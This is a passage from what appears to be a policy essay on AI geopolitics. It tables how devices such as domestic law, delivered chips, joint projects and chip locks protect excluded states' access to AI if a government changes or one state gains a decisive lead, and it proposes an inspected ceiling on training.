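A new government may dislike what its predecessor promised. A large shift in power is more dangerous, because even the government that made the promise may then want to break it. The devices differ in how well they protect against these two events.

| Device | New government in a leading state | One leading state gains a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|
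| Domestic law | Helps until the government repeals or ignores it | Little protection |
| Long notice and a survival clause | Strong legal claim | Little protection |
| Equal-treatment clause | Helps once someone has been admitted | Little protection |
| Chips already delivered | Strong protection | Useful until they become obsolete |
| Share in a joint project | Strong if members host the sites | Covers only sites and models outside the leader's control |
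| Foreign suppliers | Strong while suppliers are willing to act | Fades as the leader replaces them |
| Joint action | Strong if the group holds together | Fades as the leader stops needing the others' restraint |
| Shared keys on the leader's chips | Strong, if the technology works | Fails once the leader has enough unlocked chips |

The risk that an election will undo the promise is easier to manage. A new president can cancel an executive accord in a day, but cannot recall chips already delivered to another continent or cancel commitments made by the Dutch government. The best protection against an ordinary change of policy is therefore to deliver part of the promise early and make countries that want it kept responsible for another part.

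No device in the table would reliably bind a state that gained a decisive lead. Legal duties and reputation lose their force when a state no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Such a state could also replace foreign suppliers or make chips without locks. Chips already delivered would still run, but a state with much better AI might be able to disable them through a cyberattack.

An excluded state would do better to prevent such a lead than to insure against one. It could agree to restrain itself only while the leading states keep their training below an agreed ceiling, with inspectors checking both sides. The ceiling would keep the gap small enough for the other penalties to matter, and a leading state that broke it would reveal its intentions before its advantage became decisive. Amodei and OpenAI now favour slowing frontier development for safety reasons, so excluded states would have some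 allies inside the leading ones, but they would still have to persuade those allies to give up the part of the plan that keeps the United States ahead.
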